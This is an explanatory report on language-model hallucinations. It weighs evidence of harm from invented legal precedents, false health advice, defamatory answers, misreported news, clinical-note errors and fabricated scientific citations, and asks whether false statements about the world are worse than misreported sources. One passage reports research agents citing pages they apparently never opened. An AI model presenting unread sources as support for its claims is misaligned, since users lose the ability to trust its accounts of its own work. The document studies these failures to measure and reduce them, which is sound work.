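Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, so users could not easily tell from the wording which answers to doubt. People who don't know a subject may leave out details because they don't realise those details matter, but few would omit the name of the person they are asking about. The experiment is therefore only a rough guide to novices' questions.

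### Questions outside a person's own field

Knowing a subject may do little to protect a person overall, even if it protects them well within that subject, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. A cardiologist may rarely need to ask what a common heart drug does, but may ask about tax, plumbing or a child's rash.

Suppose a specialist asks 100 questions of a chatbot that answers 10% of questions falsely, whatever the subject. The specialist rejects 60% of the false answers in their own field and 15% of those outside it. At these invented rates, the number of false answers they fail to reject depends on which questions they ask. It is four if all the questions are in their field and an average of 8.5 if none are.

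| Questions within the specialist's field | False answers accepted | Reduction compared with having no specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 8.05 | 5% |
| 50 of 100 | 6.25 | 26% |

The calculation assumes that people are equally willing to rely on a chatbot inside and outside their field. Some people say they are more careful with subjects they know little about. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in unfamiliar areas, but relied on it heavily for everyday ones.

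Such caution could partly make up for a lack of knowledge, but only 11% of participants described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation. Self-reports are also weak evidence of how often people are misled. Of the participants who used language models, 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, but they could report only those they had noticed.

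## What harm has each kind of hallucination done?

The largest public record of harm from hallucinations comes from the courts, where lawyers and litigants have relied on nonexistent precedents, a form of fact-conflicting hallucination. The evidence on other false statements about the world consists mainly of lawsuits and the cases of individual patients. The evidence on misreported source material comes mostly from tests in which reviewers compared a model's output with the source.

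### Invented precedents

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held 712 cases at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 by 23 November 2026.

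The quarterly case counts for 2026 fall from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, but the real decline may be smaller. The four counts add up to 1,390, so the other 944 cases in the database are from earlier years, over 200 more than it held when 2025 ended. Charlotin apparently added many older cases late, so the counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow too.

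*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Many judges only issue a warning. Others impose fines, such as the $17,200 that a lawyer in Alabama had to pay in April 2026. An Iowa appeals court treated a self-represented litigant's arguments as abandoned because no valid authority supported them, and a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that when English prosecutors cited a fictitious case to the High Court, the judges called this "unsatisfactory" but decided that it did not affect the outcome.

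Invented precedents appeared in a judge's order in a Georgia murder case. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor opposing her used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order rejecting the request, and did not check the citations. In September 2025, the trial court issued an order that was largely the prosecutor's work. The Georgia Supreme Court found nine citations in the order that either did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor then identified twelve more bad citations in her trial briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief.

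In its May 2026 judgment, published by FindLaw as *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, the court cancelled the order and required a new one that neither side's lawyers may draft. It also suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The court did not decide whether Payne should get a new trial, and that question went back to the trial court almost eight months after the first order, although Payne had no part in the error.

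### False health information

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic in such amounts. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed paranoia and hallucinations, and stayed for three weeks.

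The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the response included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for purposes such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true answer that was dangerously incomplete. If so, one of the best-documented injuries linked to a chatbot's health information did not involve a fact-conflicting hallucination.

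In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found that the AI summaries above Google's search results wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists recommend the opposite, because patients need the calories to withstand treatment. The investigation documented the advice but did not document a patient who had followed it.

To document harm from a false health answer, someone has to have a record of the answer, show that the patient believed it, and connect the resulting decision to an injury. Doctors usually see only the injury, so a small number of published cases is weak evidence that such harm is rare.

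### False accusations

A chatbot can harm people who have never used it by making false statements about them. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. The answer also contained true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once it began searching the web for information about people, but the false data might still be in the model. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, so such a complaint does not require proof that anyone believed the accusation.

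A false statement alone is usually not enough to win a defamation case. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after a journalist got an answer from ChatGPT that Walters had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit. The journalist established that this was false and did not publish it. In May 2025 a judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given the chatbot's warnings and the circumstances, and partly because Walters had not shown any damage.

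The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. They settled in August 2025 without a ruling on whether Meta was liable. Two months later, Starbuck sued Google over other false statements.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because an AI summary had falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. The company says that customers cancelled contracts as a result and that it lost money. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

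These disputes are a poor measure of how much harm false accusations do. Walters lost even though the accusation was false, and Starbuck's settlement does not show how many people believed the chatbot. Someone who misses out on a job because an employer read a false answer might never learn the reason, and so never sue.

### Misreported news

A chatbot that answers news questions from retrieved articles can misreport a source as well as get the facts wrong. In a test published in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them about the news. BBC journalists who knew the topics reviewed the answers, according to Owen (2025).

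The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, on a larger round. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 shared questions, with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 of the answers. The table gives results from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

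| Answers with a significant problem | BBC, first round (362 answers) | BBC, second round (237 answers) | All 22 broadcasters (2,709 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | 45% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% | 14% |

The overall improvement in the BBC's tests is probably not due to chance, though the BBC tested mostly paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second. The drop in accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

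Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers. This figure overstates how often the assistants misreported a source, because it also includes answers that gave no source. Much of it came from Gemini, which had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three assistants.

Errors in quotations are easier to measure because a reviewer can compare the words with the original. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. For example, a trade union leader said her members could not afford "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity quoted her as objecting to "drastic pay reductions". The meaning barely changed, but she had not said those words. ChatGPT made a more serious error when it attributed a Ukrainian minister's praise for a minerals deal to President Zelensky, even though the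 article it cited named the right speaker.

The accuracy category mixes different kinds of hallucination. Gemini's claim that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in the UK was a fact-conflicting hallucination, because the new law banned only selling and supplying them. Copilot's answer that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford was faithful to the BBC article it cited, but the article was from 2006, so the answer was almost 20 years out of date. Gemini's claim that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items" contradicted both the facts and the White House page it cited, which presented the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

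None of these results shows that a reader acted on an error. The harm the EBU describes falls mainly on the people and organisations the assistants misreported. For example, ChatGPT cited a BBC article when it wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man was exonerated. The article said they had begun the new investigation while his appeal was still under way, and the BBC's reviewer considered the mistake unfair to the police. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

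The reviewers worked for organisations that want stricter rules for AI companies, which might have led them to judge the assistants too harshly, but they were unusually well placed to notice when an assistant had misreported their own journalism. The larger concern is that the 45% figure describes models that developers have since replaced, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted it in July 2026. The newer audit of chatbots on stories from BBC regional services measured whether answers were right or wrong, not whether they had faults of sourcing or quotation, so it cannot show whether these faults have become less common.

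Invented quotations have also harmed the people who published them. A technology reporter lost his job in 2026 over AI-invented quotations in an article (Axios, *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, 2026).

### Clinical notes and transcripts

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical record. If the software adds a symptom that the patient never mentioned, that is an input-conflicting hallucination, and it may put a false statement about the patient into a record that other doctors will rely on.

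Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of these as major, meaning the error could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so there was roughly one major hallucination for every five notes. These were experimental notes, and a doctor who read them carefully could have removed the errors before they affected a patient.

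Errors can also enter before the summary, when software turns speech into text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper transcription system on recordings that included people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these had potentially harmful content, such as violence. In one recording, a speaker talked about a boy and an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people.

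A language model that summarises such a transcript could faithfully report the killing, and its summary would match the transcript but not the conversation. A reviewer can catch this error only by listening to the recording, which is impossible if the clinic deletes its recordings.

Both studies measured errors and assessed their possible consequences, but did not follow patients to find out whether the errors led to wrong treatment. They therefore can't show how often patients were injured.

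### Real cases cited for the wrong point

In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with about 200 legal questions and found that the tools still hallucinated 17–33% of the time, despite using retrieval (2025 article, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). They counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support its claim. The rates therefore combine fact-conflicting and input-conflicting hallucinations, and they describe the products as they were two years ago.

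Searching for the case name exposes an invented case within seconds, but a misrepresented case looks sound because the search finds a real decision. Hicks notes that only a careful reading of the decision catches this error. Hicks also cites newer tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, or conceded points the client did not need to give up. A needless concession can lose a case even if it contains no false statement, so it may do harm without being a hallucination.

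Charlotin labels hallucinations in the database as fabricated material, false quotations or misrepresented sources, which allows a rough comparison. The table sorts the 50 most recent decisions, dated 22 April to 6 May 2026, in a copy of the database from early May.

| What the court found or implied | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Fabricated material only | 27 |
| Fabricated material together with false quotations or misrepresented sources | 15 |
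| False quotations or misrepresented sources only | 6 |
| No type recorded | 2 |

Fabrication appears in 42 of the 50 decisions and misreporting in 21. The two often occur in the same filing, as they did in Payne's case. The Georgia Supreme Court applied the same rule and penalty to both. The difference did not change the harm to Payne either, because the trial court could not properly base its order on a real case that said something else.

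The database lists a legal research product as the tool used in three of the 50 decisions, and all three involve fabricated cases. These labels may depend on the lawyers' own explanations, but if they are right, even products built around a legal database did not keep invented cases out of court.

### Self-contradiction

There is very little evidence of harm from context-conflicting hallucinations. The EBU gives one example from real products. In May 2025, a Dutch broadcaster asked Copilot who the Pope was, and Copilot named Francis but added that he had died on 21 April. ChatGPT and Gemini also named Francis but did not mention his death, so only Copilot's answer contained a contradiction that could alert the reader. All three answers were also fact-conflicting, since Leo XIV was already Pope.

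This gap exists partly because nobody has been counting self-contradictions. Neither Charlotin's three labels nor the broadcasters' five criteria include them. A reviewer who noticed a contradiction would have had to record it as an accuracy problem, and a judge who found one in a brief might just call the argument weak. The absence of documented harm is therefore only slight evidence that self-contradiction is harmless.

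### Errors that belong to two kinds

Suppose a lawyer asks a model to summarise a client's documents, and the summary cites a court decision that appears in none of them and does not exist. Like the summary that named Melbourne as Australia's capital, the citation is both input-conflicting and fact-conflicting. A study that assigns it to only one kind undercounts the other, and if the study counts it under both, the totals add up to more than the number of errors.

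The accusation against Walters was also two kinds of hallucination at once. The journalist had given ChatGPT a link to the lawsuit and asked for a summary, so the answer misreported a document and made a false claim about a person. Without the link, the same sentence would have been only fact-conflicting. An invented quotation is just as hard to classify, because its kind depends on whether the model had been given the interview, and a published correction may not include that detail.

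*New sources of inaccuracy* opens with an example from February 2025, when Google's AI summaries presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The summary was faithful to the page's literal words, but its content was false, and it misrepresented its source by presenting a joke as news.

Studies of harm work better when they record faithfulness and factuality separately for each error, because they can then compare errors that are only unfaithful with errors that are only false. None of the records described here consistently separates the two.

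### Why the counts are not rates

Fabricated cases dominate the court database partly because they are easier to catch than misrepresented ones. Suppose that equal numbers of filings contain each kind of error, and that courts catch 60% of the fabrications but 15% of the misrepresentations. The database would then contain four times as many fabrications as misrepresentations. The true detection rates are unknown, but the database is clearly biased toward fabrications.

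An invented case is also easier to blame on AI than a misread one. In 42 of the 50 decisions above, the database lists the use of AI as "implied", meaning that no specific tool was established. Lawyers misread real cases long before language models existed, so a judge who finds a misreading has less reason to suspect AI. The same is true in academic publishing. According to a feature in Nature, papers often misdescribed the work they cited before generative AI, but researchers regard wholly fabricated references as a different problem.

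The broadcasters' study avoids much of this bias because journalists examined every answer, not only those that drew complaints. It found that sourcing problems were more common than accuracy problems, the reverse of the pattern in the courts. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, since the assistants in the study were asked to use particular sources. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to treat the court figures as evidence that models invent things more often than they misreport them.

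Even for invented cases, the database gives no rate per use. Calculating one would require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI, including the accurate ones and those whose errors a lawyer removed before filing. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered, but that judgment depends on a total that nobody has. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) reports that 64% of entries concern people representing themselves and 18% concern lawyers, but warns that these figures do not establish which group makes more errors. Some entries involve only suspected uses of AI.

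The available records over-represent fields that publish their mistakes. Judges explain their decisions in public, so an invented precedent can leave a permanent record even when it does little damage. Patients, employers and savers rarely leave a comparable one.

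## Do the reasons for ranking this error first hold up?

The view that fact-conflicting hallucinations are the most serious kind rests on argument rather than measurement. Zhang and colleagues observe that recent research concentrates on them "despite the importance of the other two types" and suggest two possible reasons. One is that researchers had already studied the other types in older systems such as translation software, whereas false statements about the world are harder to study because there is no single authoritative source to check them against. The other is that fact-conflicting hallucinations "tend to have more side effects" in practical use. Zhang and colleagues do not name these side effects or cite a study that counted them.

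According to *Drowzee*, such errors have "the potential for more serious consequences by misleading users". Yang and colleagues call them "particularly concerning" because they can mislead people who lack expertise. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls factual errors "particularly dangerous".

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *Drowzee* offers data comparing the harm from different kinds of hallucination. Yang and colleagues measured how often four models gave false answers (17–55%, depending on the model and the test), but they had no comparable figure for how often the models misreported sources. The agreement between the papers adds little support for the ranking, because *Drowzee* cites an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' survey for its classification, and all three papers describe the people at risk in almost the same words, as users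 who know less about the subject.

Four arguments could support the ranking: users have nothing at hand to check a false statement against, people who ask a question tend to know little about the subject, false claims spread into other texts, and researchers would hardly study a minor problem so much.

### Sources that people could read but don't

Someone who asks for a summary of a contract can check it against the contract, but someone who asks who Afonso II's mother was has nothing at hand to compare the answer with. If people catch more of the errors they can check on the spot, false statements about the world will do more damage than equally common misreports of a text the user supplied.

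This assumes that people look at the source, which they mostly don't. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on a source cited in it. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Many of the visits probably involved simple questions with correct answers, so the 1% does not show what people do when they have a reason to doubt the summary.

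Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave people a reason to check by asking 12 students to put questions to nine chatbots, study the answers and judge their accuracy. Even so, hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and the students had little at stake in questions such as why leaves change colour.

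A survey of employees by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, cited by Ryser and colleagues, suggests the same habit. In it, 66% trusted a model's output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much.

The click studies cover pages that a system found, not documents that a user supplied. People who upload a report they wrote themselves may notice a mistake from memory. But people also upload documents to avoid reading them, and then they are no better able to notice a mistake than the person asking about Afonso II.

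Even people who have the document open can miss errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a PDF. Some had only the PDF, some also saw passages picked out by a search tool, and some saw explanations written by a language model. Both aids made checking more efficient, but the explanations led people to rely more on the answers and made them worse at detecting wrong ones.

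Links can also make an answer more persuasive. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people were more confident in AI responses that came with sources. Checking the sources helped them decide when to rely on the system, although it did not eliminate overreliance. A reader who sees the links but opens none may therefore trust a false answer more without being any more likely to notice the error.

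One careful reader, such as an editor or an opposing lawyer, is enough to catch a checkable error, and a defender of the ranking could point this out. But the same reader can also check many false statements about the world, often faster. For example, invented court cases are quicker to expose than misdescribed ones. A reader who has the source at hand doesn't have to search for the evidence, but still has to read it.

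### Not knowing the subject and not knowing the document

People rarely ask questions when they already know the answers, so they are often badly placed to notice a false one. Experiments suggest that wrong answers mislead novices more than experts. But the ranking requires that ignorance make false statements harder to notice than misreports, and comparing novices with experts doesn't show that.

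A person who asks for a summary of a 90-page report also lacks the knowledge to catch errors, because they don't know what the report says. Expertise may not help them much. A pharmacist could notice that a chatbot had misstated the usual dose of a common drug, but would have to look up a particular trial to catch a mistake about the dose it used, unless the number was implausible.

The table gives what one would expect from this reasoning. It does not come from an experiment.

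| Reader | False statement about the subject | Misreport of a source they have not read | Misreport of a source they have read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Unlikely to notice | Unlikely to notice | May notice |
| Expert | May notice | Unlikely to notice unless it is implausible | Likely to notice |

Novices find false statements about established knowledge harder to catch than misreports of a source only if they have read the source. When experts haven't read the source, they may find the misreport harder to catch. So even though most people are novices on most subjects, it doesn't follow that false statements about established knowledge are generally harder to catch.

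Zhang and colleagues themselves note that fluent writing makes input-conflicting and context-conflicting hallucinations, as well as fact-conflicting ones, harder to detect, because "simple superficial patterns" no longer reveal them.

### False claims that leave the conversation

A false statement can mislead people who never saw the conversation it came from. Someone may copy it into an article, other writers may repeat it, and developers may train later models on those texts. An inaccurate summary of a private contract is unlikely to spread as widely.

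The best evidence on this comes from scientific references, because researchers can check whether a cited work exists. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections for titles that matched no known work. Some references fail to match for other reasons, such as formatting, so the researchers used the rate before language models became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. Assuming the trend up to August continued, they estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, with only a few in most affected papers.

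Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, led a separate audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. Topaz started it after an AI tool inserted a nonexistent reference into a commentary Topaz was writing. Topaz missed the error when checking the references, but a journal editor questioned it. According to the interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"; 林, 2026), the audit found that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. They were about 57% more common in review articles than in other papers, which matters because clinical guidelines build on reviews.

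Both audits found a sharp rise, but their estimates of its scale differ. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, the archive both audits used, were hallucinated in August 2025. At their sample's average of about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, more than 20 times Topaz's figure. The methods probably explain much of the gap, since Topaz's team tried to identify individual fabrications and exclude innocent mistakes, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess. Neither audit proves that AI wrote every reference it counted, and Topaz also mentions businesses that sell ready-made papers as a possible cause.

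Researchers have measured some of the steps by which a nonexistent reference spreads, but not all of them.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It passes the moderators of arXiv, a site for papers that journals have not yet reviewed | An estimated 78.8% do (Zhao and colleagues) |
| It survives from a biology preprint into the published article | 85.3% do (Zhao and colleagues) |
| The published paper stays uncorrected | 98.4% of affected biomedical papers at the time of the audit (Topaz) |
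| It gets its own entry in Google Scholar | The rate has risen steeply since 2024 (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Other papers cite the affected paper | Topaz says this happens but gives no figure |
| A later model learns it and repeats it | Predicted, not measured |

These percentages come from different collections, so multiplying them would not give the chance of getting through every step. Zhao and colleagues expect the last step to happen because developers often train models on the same open papers. *GhostCite* (2026) also presents that step as a risk rather than a finding.

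An experiment with a made-up disease shows how a published falsehood can get back into chatbots' answers. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by looking at screens and rubbing one's eyes. The team published two blog posts and two fake preprints about it, Smithsonian Magazine reports. Within weeks, according to Futurism, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies.

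Developers usually take longer than a few weeks to train and release a model, so the chatbots may well have found the preprints through web search. If so, their answers were faithful to a source but still false. Because the team planted the falsehood, the experiment cannot show how often false claims invented by a model end up in chatbot answers this way.

Invented people have spread too. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that language models asked to make up an expert tend to reuse a few names, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. These two appear together in fiction and on AI-generated pages about healthcare and academic subjects. Such names also appear in research groups on ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, and Google Scholar indexes them. The false claim arises when someone publishes the expert as real, since a model that makes one up on request has not hallucinated.

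*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 100 fabricated citations at a leading AI conference, argues that a citation implies that earlier work has established something, which is false if the work does not exist. Some researchers might still say that invented references do very little damage, since a bad reference doesn't invalidate a paper's own results. The argument against invented references is convincing where a claim depends on the reference, but less so where the reference is one of many in a list of background reading. The analysis also predicts that researchers will waste time looking for nonexistent sources, but it does not measure this.

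A bigger problem for the ranking is that misreports spread as well. Zhao and colleagues say that nonexistent titles are the most detectable form of the problem, and that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common and harder to detect. *Med-V1* (2026) measured the two errors separately in answers to 40 medical questions. When GPT-5 had to identify articles by DOI, a standard code for publications, 47.5% of its citations to real articles did not support the claim. With PubMed's own article numbers, the share was 85.7%. PubMed numbers its articles almost consecutively, so a wrong number usually belongs to some real article. An apparent misreport may therefore have begun as an invented number.

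Misreports can also become false statements about the world as they spread. Suppose a model summarises a medical study and reverses its finding. This is an input-conflicting hallucination, and the user could catch it by reading the study. But if the user copies the sentence into an article without naming the study, readers see only a false claim about medicine. How far an error spreads probably depends more on whether other people want the information and whether anyone publishes it than on what kind of hallucination it was originally.

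### What researchers choose to study

Zhang and colleagues say that fact-conflicting hallucination gets so much research attention partly because it was harder to study than the other kinds, which were already familiar. Neither reason makes an error more harmful, so the attention doesn't by itself show that this error is more serious.

Researchers also study what they can measure, and the literature on invented references is large partly because they are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues chose citations because a cited work either exists or doesn't, which makes fabrications easy to count across millions of papers. They say there is still no reliable way to detect misrepresented sources.

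The most common kind of hallucination also depends on the task. *HalluClear* (2026) classifies the errors of AI agents that operate a computer by clicking on items on the screen. It calls failures of world knowledge the "most archetypal" hallucinations but "quantitatively scarce" in this setting. In such a failure, an agent told to choose a mandala-style image might pick one at random because it does not know what a mandala is.

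Papers and benchmarks use the word "hallucination" for different errors, so counting them by kind would not settle the matter. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined automatic labels made by comparing an answer with a reference text. These labels often mark correct additional details as hallucinations. Removing the extra details from one set of answers reduced the rate of false alarms from 52.9% to 23.2%. A benchmark that uses such labels may therefore count many true statements as false.

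The difficulty of checking is a good reason to treat errors about obscure or disputed facts as more serious, since a user will struggle to verify a claim that researchers with databases struggle to verify. It is a poor reason for facts that any encyclopedia contains, such as the capital of France. Researchers want a method that works for every claim on every subject, and there may be no authoritative source for everything, but a user needs to check only one claim.

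### Errors of one kind with very different stakes

The opposing view is that severity depends on how someone uses an answer rather than on the kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with a wrong lift capacity. Both are fact-conflicting, but only the wrong lift capacity could lead to an injury.

Different kinds of hallucination can also be equally dangerous. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of the sign in a lift, and the model reads "8 persons" as "18 persons". This is an input-conflicting hallucination, but people who rely on it would overload the lift just as much as if the model had given the same wrong figure from memory.

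Schemes for grading medical errors often work this way. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) scores severity from 0 to 5. Within the category of treatment instructions, "stop your insulin" scores 5, while a suggestion to try a saline rinse scores 1. A response's overall score is its highest score in any category, so several trivial faults cannot add up to a catastrophic score.

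Severity varies just as widely among errors in speech transcription. *HALAS* (2026) used a language model to grade invented words in transcripts as minor, moderate or severe, based on how much they changed the meaning rather than on any injury they caused. Moderate errors were the rarest for every system tested, and most inventions either were harmless filler or badly changed the meaning. Even for systems whose inventions were mostly minor, more than 25% were severe.

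*CuraView* (2026), a system for checking hospital discharge summaries, gives its most critical grade to input-conflicting hallucinations, which here are statements that contradict the patient's own record. Statements that the record doesn't support are one level lower. This ranking makes sense in a hospital, where a wrong allergy or medicine can be dangerous, but the grades are based on how a statement relates to the record, not on a count of harmed patients. *CuraView* is therefore a counterexample to the usual ranking, but it doesn't prove that input-conflicting errors are more serious than fact-conflicting ones.

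Averages can also hide the most serious errors. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models now long out of date, had a low potential for harm on average, which doesn't rule out a few very dangerous ones.

The kind of hallucination can still matter if it affects how often errors occur or how often people notice them. Expected harm is roughly

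harm = answers × error rate × share of errors unnoticed × average harm per unnoticed error

The contrast between the acronym and the lift concerns the last factor, while the arguments about checking and ignorance concern the share of errors that go unnoticed. Someone who knows the stakes of a particular answer should give them far more weight than the kind of error. A developer who does not know what users will do with their answers may have to rely on averages, in which case differences between the kinds of error could be useful.

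### How retrieval changes the comparison

Retrieval gives the user a source to check, which seems to remove the main reason for ranking false statements first, but it also gives the model a source it can misreport. *HalluHard* measured both effects by requiring models to cite sources for their factual claims, with and without web search. An automated judge then opened the cited works and checked whether each reference was real and correct, and whether the source supported the claim. The table gives the share of claims that failed each check on questions about scientific research.

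| Model | Web search | Reference failed | Source did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | Off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | On | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search reduced both problems, but it reduced bad references more. Unsupported claims went from 2.6 times as common as bad references to about eight times as common for GPT-5.2, and from 2.2 times to about four times for Opus 4.5. One reason is that the models could not directly open PDF files, the main format for many papers.

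Newer models have since replaced these, and an unsupported claim can still be true, as when a model states a true fact but cites the wrong paper. The judge also agreed with human reviewers on only about 88% of decisions about support, compared with 97% for references. But the change in proportions is large, so users of search-based systems have more reason to worry about whether a source supports a claim than about whether the source exists.

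*HalluHard* required models to cite sources even without search. Ordinary chatbots without search often cite nothing, so they have no source to misreport. Adding retrieval to such a chatbot can therefore introduce a new kind of error, misreporting sources, even while it reduces false statements.

Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, may not read much of what they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often five systems opened the pages they linked to. Depending on the set of questions, OpenAI's Sol opened 16–30% of them and its Luna 9–19%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 fetched the full text of only 0.2–2.3%. Opus 5.5 may have read more than this, because Anthropic's search results include encrypted page content that the researchers could not see.

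Sources can also be missing when users need them most. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's AI summaries for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327, about 9%, cited no source. Summaries were less likely to cite anything when the question was longer, more complex or riskier. Users who get a summary without sources have nothing to check it against, so the original argument applies to them in full.

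### A worked comparison

As an invented example, suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, all based on sources. Two percent contain a false statement about the world, and readers miss the error in 80% of those. Another 4% misreport a source, and no answer contains both errors.

| Error | Number per 1,000 answers | Share unnoticed | Unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 20 | 80% | 16 |
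| Misreported source, when many readers check | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| Misreported source, when few readers check | 40 | 80% | 32 |

False statements rank first in one case and misreports in the other, although the error rates are the same in both. The two kinds of error rank equally when readers miss 40% of the misreports, or 16 of the 40.

How many readers would have to check the source to get below that level? Suppose, again for illustration, that people who open the source miss 10% of misreports and people who don't open it miss 90%. If a share s of readers open it, the share of misreports they miss overall is

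0.9 − 0.8s

This falls to 40% when s is 62.5%. If readers opened only 12% of sources, about the rate at which Ouyang and Narechania's students clicked on ChatGPT's references, they would miss about 80% of the misreports (last row of the table). Real misreports may be easier or harder to spot than this assumes, but the checking rates in these studies are far from 62.5%.

Either of two other changes would make the totals equal again. If only half of the answers used a source, there would be 20 misreports instead of 40, and readers would miss 80% of them, or 16. If all the answers used sources but an unnoticed misreport did half as much harm as an unnoticed false statement, 32 unnoticed misreports would do as much harm as 16 unnoticed false statements. Ranking the kinds of error for a real product therefore requires knowing how often it uses sources, how often readers read those sources and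 what readers do with the answers.

### The version of the claim that survives

One can defend the narrower claim that, when the stakes are equal, a false statement about an unfamiliar subject is harder for a user to notice than a misreport of a document the user has read or will read. This applies to a person who asks a chatbot a medical question without a source, or a lawyer who knows a client's documents well but not the area of law. It does not apply to someone who reads a summary instead of the original.

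The case for ranking false statements above self-contradictions is somewhat better, because a reader can spot a contradiction from the model's text alone. But the reader has to remember what the model said earlier, and may miss two incompatible figures that appear forty messages apart. At least one of the figures must be wrong, so a reader who misses the contradiction may also come away with a false belief.
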